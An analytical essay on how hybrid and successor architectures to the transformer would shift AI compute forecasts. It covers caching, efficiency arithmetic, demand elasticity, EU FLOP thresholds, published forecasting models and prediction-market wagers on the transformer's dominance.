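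Prefix caching, which reuses work on repeated prompts, was one of MiniMax's concerns and became a major task for K3. A coding agent might send a request with 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and 4,000 new ones. If the server has kept the earlier work, it processes only the new tokens; otherwise it processes about a hundred times as many. Moonshot reports in its launch post that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input instead of $3.00.

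To reuse the linear layers' work, the server needs saved copies of their states. vLLM saves these every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, according to SemiAnalysis. The copies take up more memory as conversations get longer, so the linear layers' memory use isn't constant in practice. Moonshot contributed its caching code to vLLM, and vLLM (2026) describes working with Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD so that others could run K3 from the day the weights came out.

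Much of this work only has to be done once, so the next company to switch will have less to build than Moonshot did. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, attributes the obstacles MiniMax listed to particular implementations, not to inherent limits of efficient attention. By late 2026, developers had working methods for prefix caching and speculative decoding with linear layers, although storing the layers' states in very low precision could still reduce accuracy.

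### The risk of a large run

The risk of failure can outweigh a modest saving in compute. Suppose a hybrid cuts the training compute for a planned transformer by 1.2×, or about 17%. If the run fails, the developer has to train the transformer after all, so the hybrid saves compute on average only if its chance of failure is below 17%. With a saving of 1.5×, the limit is 33%. The acceptable risk would be higher if the hybrid also generated text more efficiently, and lower once the delay from a failed run is counted.

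Small tests reduce this risk but can't remove it, as MiniMax found with its hybrid's multi-hop reasoning and numerical precision. Sun adds that getting statistically reliable results on harder tasks takes far more experimental compute, and that the result of a comparison can reverse when the training data change.

Moonshot tested KDA in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, about nine months before releasing K3, which also uses KDA and is 58 times as large. K3's success should make other developers more willing to try a hybrid, but they have less reason to because sparse attention has also succeeded. MiniMax and DeepSeek both used it to reduce the compute needed for long contexts while keeping more of the transformer's familiar design.

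### Converting a trained transformer

Developers can also avoid some of the risk by training a transformer first and converting it afterwards. *The Mamba in the Llama*, a 2024 paper, showed one way to do this. Linear attention uses queries, keys and values much as ordinary attention does, so a converted layer can start with the weights the transformer learned. Developers then train the new model to reproduce the original's outputs, a form of distillation. In the paper, a hybrid that kept a quarter of the transformer's attention layers performed about as well as the original on chat benchmarks.

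The choice of layers to keep matters because some attention heads specialise in retrieval. Sun's team found that leaving these heads unchanged reduced the damage from conversion, but that finding all of them by hand was nearly impossible. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) instead selects layers using KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of predictions differs from another.

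Converting a model to sparse attention changes less, because the model keeps its keys, values and softmax. Lai and colleagues add a small component that scores blocks of text, and first train it while the model still uses full attention. Once the scores match the attention layers' own pattern, the model reads only the selected blocks. They report almost no loss of quality. By contrast, MiniMax's conversion to sliding windows failed, and that model had no way to select which distant tokens to read.

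For forecasts, the main limitation of conversion is that it comes after pretraining, the expensive part of training. It can make an existing model cheaper to run and speed up later reinforcement learning. But the model was already pretrained as a transformer, so the developer doesn't benefit from any advantage hybrids have in learning from each token. Conversion could therefore spread the savings in text generation quickly, but developers would have to wait until their next large run to save on pretraining.

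## How far a new architecture would move a forecast

A hybrid that needs 1.5 times less compute to train would bring a forecast date forward by about two months, if the forecast doesn't already allow for improvements of that kind. If it does, the date would hardly move. An architecture would need a one-time gain of about 12×, or an advantage that keeps growing with scale, to move the date by a year or more.

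### A one-time gain on top of the trend

Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone once effective compute reaches a certain level, and effective compute grows by a factor G each year. A new architecture then multiplies effective compute by g. The milestone arrives earlier by the time the old trend would have taken to supply the same factor:

time saved in years = ln g / ln G

Two widely used estimates are that physical compute grows 4.1× a year and software efficiency 3×, which makes G 12.3. The table shows the months saved at that rate and at two others. The 50× column combines Epoch AI's 5× for compute with Anson Ho's best guess of 10× for software. In the last column, physical compute has stopped growing, but software still improves 3× a year.

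| One-time gain | Months saved at 12.3× a year | At 50× a year | At 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 1.5× | 1.9 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 1.9× | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 7× | 9.3 | 6.0 | 21 |
| 77× | 21 | 13 | 47 |

The gains from 1.3× to 1.9× span the projected token savings for hybrids. The last two rows are low and high estimates of what the transformer saved over the LSTM in 2017. On current trends, even another gain as large as the high estimate would bring a forecast date forward by less than two years.

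A given gain saves less time when the background trend is faster, so someone who believes that software improves 10× a year should worry less about missing a new architecture than someone who believes it improves 3× a year.

Uncertainty about the rate of software progress moves a forecast much more than a hybrid does. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 5× a year. If software progress is at the bottom of Ho's 80% range, 2× a year, the milestone is three years away. If it is at the top, 50× a year, the milestone is 15 months away. That 21-month gap is about ten times what a 1.5× gain from a hybrid would save.

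The last column probably understates the time saved, because software progress would also slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months with a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, a 1.9× gain would save about a year, compared with seven months in the table.

The formula also assumes that every developer adopts the architecture at once. If adoption takes two years, a 1.5× gain adds about 22% a year to the trend for two years and then nothing. An analyst who looked only at those two years could mistake the temporary boost for a lasting acceleration.

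### When the trend already includes the gain

In the earlier example of double counting, four years of software progress at 3× a year already included about 2.4× from new architectures, so an architectural gain of that size would leave the forecast date unchanged. If a 1.5× hybrid were the only architectural advance in those years, the milestone would arrive about two months later than forecast. A 10× advance instead would bring it forward by about seven months.

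There is also an economic argument that gains above the trend don't last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments, the model says:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ

Both λ and φ are positive, so a lucky discovery that raises A by half uses up some of the easier improvements and slows the growth that follows. Growth stays below normal until E catches up, and by then A is back on the path it would have followed anyway. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments have a half-life of months if compute keeps growing at its current rate. In this model, a new architecture could bring forward a milestone expected next year but would barely affect one expected in 2035.

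The model may underestimate how much new architectures can contribute. It assumes that every gain draws on the same stock of ideas, but a new architecture can make new ideas available. For example, researchers spent years finding improvements to the transformer that had no equivalent for LSTMs. The model also leaves out research labour, a simplification that Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is open to dispute.

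### A better scaling exponent

A better exponent changes the growth rate as well as the level. Let the reducible loss of the old architecture fall with compute as k × C^−a, and that of the new one as m × C^−b, where k and m are constants. To find the compute C_old that the old architecture would need to match the new one, set the two losses equal and solve:

k × C_old^−a = m × C^−b

C_old = (k/m)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

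If b equals a, the new architecture is better by a constant factor of (k/m)^(1/a), a one-time gain like those in the table above. If b is larger than a, compute measured in old-architecture units grows as C^(b/a), which is faster than physical compute for as long as physical compute keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio (b/a) of about 1.39. If physical compute grows 4.1× a year, the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer grows by 4.1^1.39, or about 7×, a year. The extra factor of about 1.7 a year is apparent software progress, which they put at 63% when they measured against LSTMs.

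The next table applies the same arithmetic to a successor to the transformer. In each exponent row, the new architecture only matches the transformer today, and other software progress continues at 3× a year. The smaller improvement in the exponent, from 0.1113 to 0.1168, is the one Chen and colleagues reported for their growing, rescaled transformer. It raises the growth rate from 4.1× to 4.4× a year.

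| Change | Months saved on a milestone 2 years away | 5 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 1.5× | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent 5% larger | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Exponent 39% larger, as from LSTM to transformer | 4 | 11 | 21 |

An exponent improvement as large as the one Chen and colleagues reported would take about six years to save as much time as a single 1.5× gain. The larger improvement would matter a lot to a forecast for the late 2030s. Its effect could be larger than the table shows, because other software improvements may act like extra compute for the new architecture. If so, the exponent would apply to them as well, so effective compute would grow about 33× a year instead of 12.3×, and a milestone five years away would arrive 17 months early.

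On a logarithmic chart, a one-time gain raises the trend line without changing its slope. To make the slope steeper without a better exponent, researchers would have to keep finding one-time gains faster than they did during the period used to measure the trend. One additional 1.5× gain every two years would raise the growth rate from 12.3× a year to about 15×, and would bring a milestone five years away forward by four or five months.

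Progress could also speed up if better AI systems did more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for this feedback to sustain itself, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has to increase the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, counting the effect of more capable AI on research. In the paper's calibration, each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9% per point, though this has been rising.

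If the feedback passed that threshold, a new architecture would raise the growth rate afterward. But with other inputs fixed, it would only skip the stretch of progress it replaced, so every later milestone would come earlier by the same amount of time, however explosive the growth.

### Assumptions that would stop holding

A forecast can include a one-time efficiency gain from a new architecture without changing its structure. A better scaling exponent would conflict with the assumption that lets forecasters use a single number for efficiency, which is that old and new methods have parallel scaling curves. If the curves diverge, the efficiency gain varies with scale, so "effective compute" no longer has one value.

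*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses such a single number and lists it as a limitation. A new architecture might let models do tasks they couldn't do before while barely reducing the compute needed for those they can already do. The shell-game experiments with Olmo Hybrid are a small example, because the hybrid succeeded where the transformer did no better than chance. If a milestone depended on an ability like that, a date shift calculated from loss would be too small.

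Many forecasts also assume that software improves at a constant rate whatever happens to compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the rate is proportional to the growth of experimental compute. They apply the model to the evaluation group METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that agents will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

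No plausible hybrid would make up for a delay of that length. If the growth rate of compute halved, effective compute would grow about 3.5× a year instead of 12.3×. A 1.5× gain would then save about four months instead of two.

A third assumption is that training and running models take fixed shares of compute. *GATE* relaxes it by letting developers replace training compute with more computation per answer:

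equivalent training compute = training compute × r^(1/m)

If a hybrid architecture halved the compute needed to generate long answers, a developer could let the model reason twice as long with the same compute. The benefit would be equivalent to using 1.4 to 2 times as much training compute, or roughly two to three months of progress. However, most single techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference.

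The developer could instead move the freed chips to training. By the earlier estimate, this would give it 1.25 to 2 times as much training compute, which would save about one to three months. The two savings can't be added together, because the same chips can't be used for both purposes.

Gains that depend on scale would also undermine forecasts that treat compute and software as separate trends. With the LSTM and transformer exponents, if compute growth fell from 4.1× to 2× a year, apparent software progress would fall from 1.7× to 1.3× a year. A forecaster who modelled a compute slowdown but kept the old software trend would therefore expect the milestone too early.

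Forethought points out that scale dependence could also work in the other direction. Larger compute budgets may make whole groups of previously useless algorithms worth using, and some groups may offer more room for improvement than others. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find at a fixed budget of 10^32 FLOP. This is a reason for wider error bars, since nobody has evidence about what such a group would contain.

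### Would efficiency reduce spending on compute?

All these calculations assume that physical compute grows as it would have without the new architecture. But a developer that needs less compute for a given model might buy fewer chips, or it might buy more because more uses are now worth paying for. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

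If efficiency improves by a factor of g and prices fall to match, use rises by a factor of g^ε, where ε is the size of the price elasticity of demand. Each unit of use needs g times fewer FLOP, so total FLOP change by a factor of g^(ε−1). Demand for compute therefore falls if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

If an architecture improves efficiency by a factor of g and the elasticity of demand for compute is ε, effective compute grows by a factor of g^ε, so the time saved is multiplied by ε. With a 1.5× gain and an elasticity of 1.42, developers would use 19% more FLOP, and the date would move forward by nearly three months, compared with two if their FLOP use stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would use 18% fewer FLOP, but the date would still move forward by one month, so lower demand for chips doesn't by itself mean slower progress.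 These figures assume that training budgets respond as strongly and as quickly as the use of finished models, which may not be true.

Estimates of the elasticity are weak. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes its estimate of 1.42 as empirical, but the number comes from a simulation in which prices suddenly halve. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of real use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It finds that demand is inelastic overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect for very cheap models. Part of its evidence is that customers use expensive models heavily, but those models are also better, so this doesn't show how use would change if the same model became cheaper.

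*GATE* gives an economic reason to expect more investment. Better software immediately raises the output of every installed chip, whereas better hardware helps only new purchases. AI can then automate more tasks, the economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Two features of the model limit this extra investment. Building chips and data centres costs disproportionately more when investment accelerates, and tasks that AI can't yet do may limit the value of the tasks it can do. *GATE* also has a single planner instead of competing companies and no market prices, so it can't be used to test how customers react to a price cut.

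The effect on training spending also depends on whether a new architecture saves tokens or parameters. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist choosing model size and the amount of training data to maximise profit. Merrill also led the work on Olmo Hybrid. In the version where compute is the constraint and the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, an architecture that needs 1.5 times fewer tokens raises the ceiling on profitable training spending by the same factor, because each token supports a larger model that is worth training. An architecture that needs 1.5 times fewer parameters lowers the ceiling by about 15%.

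The results change when the developer runs out of data. Better hardware then reduces spending, because the company can't use the extra operations. A linear layer that only saves FLOP per token would have the same effect. An architecture that needs fewer tokens would still raise spending, since the fixed stock of data could train a larger model. Most of the measured advantage of hybrids comes from needing fewer tokens, so the model suggests that they would increase spending whether or not data runs out.

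Hao and Merrill also ask whether actual training budgets grow faster than their model can justify. Their comparison isn't informative, because it measures growth in FLOP against a limit in dollars.

Labs' behavior so far fits the view that efficiency doesn't reduce spending. Frontier training costs have risen about 3.5× a year while efficiency improved several-fold a year. Moonshot's K3 recipe was 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, yet K3 activates 3.25 times as many parameters per token, so training it took more compute unless Moonshot cut the number of training tokens by more than two-thirds. Josephson cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training, up to what they can afford.

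Amodei's company benefits from investors believing this, and the spending record doesn't show that efficiency gains caused budgets to rise. Companies might have raised their budgets just as quickly without those gains, because they expected larger models to be worth more. A company that always spends everything it can raise would respond to a new architecture by training a better model on the same number of chips, which corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1.

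Demand for compute would be most likely to fall if customers were satisfied with existing models, if developers lacked the data to use more compute, or if a developer wanted only to match a rival. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on export-limited chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on faster chips. But DeepSeek couldn't freely buy more of the best chips, so its small run doesn't show that it would have chosen to use less compute.

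### Legal thresholds stated in FLOP

Some laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, and every efficiency gain makes that proxy less reliable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and so classifies it as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models have to assess risks, test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

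The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since then, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 took about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. At 10× a year, it took 10^22, which is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A hybrid architecture with a 1.5× saving would lower the requirement from 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of compute, this saving should be compared with software progress alone. It would weaken the threshold as much as four or five months of ordinary progress at 3× a year.

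Growth in physical compute pushes more models over the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

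Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It would have to fall by about 3× a year to keep covering a fixed level of capability, and faster if a new architecture arrived. If it were meant to cover only the few largest training runs, it would have to rise by about 5× a year, and architecture would matter little. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and classify a model below it as a systemic risk, so the rules can still cover an unusually efficient model.

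Replacing full attention with linear layers also reduces the training computation that the Act counts. In the 7-billion-parameter example, switching from full attention to a three-to-one hybrid removes about 5% of the FLOP at a context of 4,096 tokens and about half at 131,072. A developer that trained mostly on very long texts could therefore drop from just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP to below the threshold without making its model less capable. Generating longer answers doesn't add to the training count, even where it substitutes for a larger training run.

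Some proposals for international agreements include a fixed cap on training compute, which would limit capabilities for longer if efficiency gains grow with scale. Forethought discusses one proposal that combines a limit of 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3× a year. If much of that decline came from using scale-dependent methods in larger runs, efficiency below the cap would improve more slowly, and restricting research would be less necessary. For example, with the LSTM and transformer exponents, an architecture that cuts the compute needed by 77× at the frontier cuts it by only about 13× in a run with a hundredth of the compute.

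The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to limit algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal under which training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If a new design's advantage over the transformer increased with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would grow about 200-fold over that range, and researchers would find it very hard to overlook.

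## How forecasters have treated a successor to the transformer

Most quantitative forecasts of AI have no separate term for a new architecture and instead include it in the rate of algorithmic progress. Their largest known error came from setting that rate too low, not from missing a replacement for the transformer. Wagers and prediction markets address replacement directly, but hybrid architectures make them hard to settle, and a forecaster would learn very little about compute from the outcomes.

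### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI's summary splits the problem into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when that much compute would become affordable.

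For a large neural network, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the requirement as:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many seconds of experience are needed to judge whether the model did well. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of such horizons the model has to train on.

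Nearly every term depends on the architectures of 2020. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, to allow for how sophisticated those architectures seemed. She derived P, about 3 × 10^14, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. An architecture that learned more from the same data would lower K or α. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, lowering α by 0.05 would cut the training data required by a factor of five.

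Cotra combined six estimates, or anchors. Three scale up neural networks with short, medium or long horizons. The others start from the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the human genome and the computation in all animal brains over evolution. For each anchor, she assumed that the requirement would halve at a steady rate until it reached a limit:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest total reduction | Years to reach the limit at 3× a year |
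|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100× | 4 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100× | 4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000× | 6 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000× | 6 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000× | 8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000× | 10 |

A new architecture would enter the forecast through these halving times, which correspond to efficiency gains of 1.2× to 1.4× a year. Cotra based them mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. The classifiers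 were all convolutional networks, so the trend did not include a change comparable to the move from LSTMs to transformers.

The limits matter as much as the rates. The last column of the table applies the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models. At that rate, the field would have reached the first two limits, which were meant to hold until 2100, by about 2024. This doesn't strictly refute Cotra, because she expected slower progress on a transformative model than on benchmarks. But a gain of 77×, the high estimate for the transformer over the LSTM in 2017, would by itself use up most of the 100× limit.

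Cotra made a separate allowance for a new paradigm. She put about a 10% probability on 2020 methods needing more compute than even the evolution anchor predicts, and she distinguished steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would make a practically impossible training run feasible. Her allowance covers the case where existing methods fail, but not a new method that lets an already feasible run use thousands of times less compute. Such a gain would exceed most of the limits in the table.

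Later users of the model kept its structure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, for example, compares Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' predictions. Its framework still has one input for algorithmic efficiency and starts from the architectures available in 2020.

Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from early 2026, traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 1.3× a year and Epoch AI puts at 3×. Cotra assumed that effective compute, which also includes growth in physical compute, would grow 3.6× a year, while Epoch's figures give 10.7×. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance the review discusses, takes 22 years at the lower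 rate and 12 at the higher. A 1.5× efficiency gain from hybrids would have shortened either period by only a few months.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the report for treating the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value rather than a distribution that changes over time. A distribution wide enough to include 3× a year would have shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

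### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Coefficient Giving, counts every kind of algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute. Davidson illustrates this by suggesting that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of about 1.6× a year. The model simulates investment in software research, so the rate of progress can change as companies spend more and as AI does more of the research.

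Davidson explicitly excludes a new paradigm. In his framework, developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by improving and scaling up current approaches. The framework can treat a state space model as another software improvement, but it doesn't cover a method that would make the existing scaling curves irrelevant. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* focuses on conclusions that he thinks hold even for readers who don't accept the framework.

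His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 from Cotra's model, because he added the effect of AI on AI research. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs behind the 2043 date with Epoch's data and, after replacing them, got 2030, which is 13 years earlier, without changing how the model treats architecture.

Davidson's later work *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, simulates a year of AI progress after AI has taken over AI research, with compute held constant. It concludes that progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today, and potentially more than 10 times, but not 30 times "absent a major paradigm shift". The estimate doesn't include such a shift, so the upper bound may not hold if one occurs.

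### AI 2027 and Epoch AI's models

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, relies partly on METR's time horizon for AI agents. A time horizon reflects everything that makes agents better, so a new architecture would appear only as faster growth in the horizon. One co-author gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even before AI sped up research. A successor to the transformer could contribute to such growth, but the estimate doesn't depend on one.

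In the story, the leading company's model gains a recurrent memory in March 2027. The memory passes internal vectors back to the network's early layers, so the model no longer has to write out all its reasoning as text. The change adds recurrence to a transformer, and its main benefit in the story is better reasoning, not cheaper training.

In December 2025 the team released a new model that returns to using effective compute. As in Davidson's model, software efficiency grows with research effort, so a new architecture would enter the model through software efficiency. The new model projected that coding would be fully automated a few years later than the earlier model did, mainly because it projected less help from AI in research before that point.

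Kokotajlo had earlier put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, and recalls getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that a method that can give 2030 or 2050 equally well only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions. The objection has some force for architecture in particular, since nobody in 2020 had good data on the parameter that accounts for architecture's effects.

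Epoch AI's direct approach model and GATE also include architecture in a single figure for software efficiency. Epoch's estimate of how fast that figure grows has risen from 2.5× a year in the direct approach model to 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess. Ho's range runs from 2× to 50× a year. After two years, its two ends differ by a factor of 625, far more than any published estimate of the compute the transformer saved when it was introduced. The range is therefore wide enough to include the gain from a successor, but it would be that wide anyway for reasons unrelated to architecture.

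### The Rush and Frankle wager

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took the other side of the bet.

Rush gave his reasons on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). The state space model S4 was doing well on several tasks. He had also been preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded that nothing important had. He took the "No" side because he was optimistic that someone in a small lab could find something radically new.

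Rush already expected to lose the bet. Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead and build whole systems around a design, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. Chip makers would then adapt their hardware to the transformer, making alternatives even harder to explore. He called it a bet on the "sociology of science" as much as on language processing, and distinguished it from the question of which architecture is best at a hundred million parameters.

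Two forecasting sites cover the same proposition. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) collects forecasts, while Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a market in play money. Manifold also has smaller markets on related questions:

| Question | Site | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers still lead on 1 January 2027 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% |
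| Same | Metaculus | 2025 | 90% |
| Same | Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% |
| Same | Manifold | August 2025 | 56% |
| Same | Manifold | April 2026 | 64% |
| The first AGI will be a transformer | Manifold | February 2026 | 44% |
| The most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will be transformer-like | Manifold | October 2025 | 63% |
| Transformers lose their dominance before 2028 | Manifold | April 2026 | 15% |
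| A significant architectural advance arrives by the end of 2026 | Manifold | September 2025 | 39% |

The Metaculus numbers come from very few people. The question by will_aldred and elifland had 13 forecasters when it stood at 72%, 16 at 90%, and 19 at 98%. Some of the rise would be expected as the deadline approached without a replacement for the transformer.

The gap between Metaculus's 98% and Manifold's 64% is harder to explain. Manifold's traders use play money and have little reason to tie up their balance for a small gain, which can leave a likely outcome priced too low. They may also have been betting on how someone would classify a hybrid. If transformers still lead, the result will be weak evidence about which group forecast better, because Metaculus gave that outcome only about 1.5 times the probability Manifold did. The opposite result would be much stronger evidence, favouring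 Manifold by 18 to 1.

### What counts as a transformer

The wager's short proposition leaves the meaning of "Transformer-like" to judgement. One Manifold trader complained that the linked page contained no real details. Another asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that he said they count as long as the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, but only another trader replied, who thought that combinations qualify if the added components wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own.

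Other markets have more detailed but conflicting rules. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if it relates tokens to one another mainly through attention, including linear attention. Kimi K3, the hybrid in which about three-quarters of the layers use linear attention, would probably qualify, and a model with no softmax attention might too. Since state space models can be written as a special case of linear attention, almost any candidate successor could count as a transformer.

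Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* counts an architecture as transformer-like even if it has state layers and recurrent connections. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as an advance if the model is also significantly better in some important respect. A model like Kimi K3 could therefore count as transformer-like in the first market and as an advance beyond the transformer in the second.

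How a market treats ties can also decide a close case. The creator of Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* promised to resolve in the transformer's favour if the result was too close to call, because no rival would clearly have surpassed it. The resolution of Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* depends solely on its creator's judgement. These smaller markets also have very few participants. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six, so its 15% reflects the opinions of very few people.

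Outsiders can't tell whether closed models contain linear layers. If a closed model leads most benchmarks on 1 January 2027, the judges of the wager may have to assume it is a transformer.

### Why the wager says little about efficiency

The wager is about which design leads, but a compute forecast depends on how much compute the leading design saves. If Rush's account of cautious developers is right, transformers could win the bet while a more efficient architecture goes unused. A hybrid could also take the lead because its developer had better data or more chips, even if its design saved no compute.

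Even a clear "No" could have little effect on forecasts, because a hybrid with a 1.5× saving could take first place on most benchmarks while bringing a milestone forward by only about two months. A modified transformer with a better scaling exponent could move a long-range forecast much further, even though Frankle would still win the bet.

One Manifold trader gave up a "No" position because they expected researchers to mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. In another market, a trader bet on transformers because a large lab was unlikely to risk a frontier run on a new design. Prices based on reasoning like this measure expected adoption rather than the merits of an architecture. They are useful to a forecaster who has already estimated how much compute a new architecture would save and needs to know when the saving will take effect.

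### The case for a larger break

According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is betting that researchers will find a new architecture with a gain as big as the transformer's over the LSTM. Going by the estimates for 2017, that gain could be from about 7× to 77×, which would save between nine months and just under two years on current trends. Altman can see unpublished research, so his view deserves some weight, but nobody can score it without a date or a measure of the gain.

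Dubach agrees that something will replace the transformer, and argues that the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that engineering can't remove. Dubach cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of text length unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dubach also estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 320 GB of cache for a million tokens.

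The proof applies to attention computed in its usual form, which models don't have to use. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, stores a million tokens in under 1 GiB and is still a transformer. The limits are a good reason to expect full attention to become rarer. But developers have been working around them for years and the trend already includes the results, so the limits are only a weak reason to expect the trend to break.

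Steven Byrnes thinks a new paradigm, closer to how the brain learns, will eventually replace large language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he writes that such a method would not rely on training data for its capabilities and, if implemented efficiently, would need very little compute to get from a random start to AGI. Researchers could run and test new versions far more quickly than they can with language models.

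By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a brain, many companies could already afford to train it, and the date of AGI would depend on when someone discovered the algorithm. Growth in compute would matter only because it let researchers run more experiments.

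Byrnes connects this to an older dispute about machine learning. One school, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow for whatever they are trying to do. The other holds that there are always many improvements left, which take thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes sides with the first because he thinks the core learning algorithm of language models has improved little since the transformer.

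For a forecast, this would mean a sudden jump followed by slow gains. Researchers would quickly bring the new paradigm close to its ceiling, so there would be little warning before AI far surpassed humans. Byrnes says the history of language models is not strong evidence for this, and other cases, such as image recognition, might be evidence against it. His argument also depends on the new paradigm existing and being within reach, and a slow trend among transformers can't establish either.

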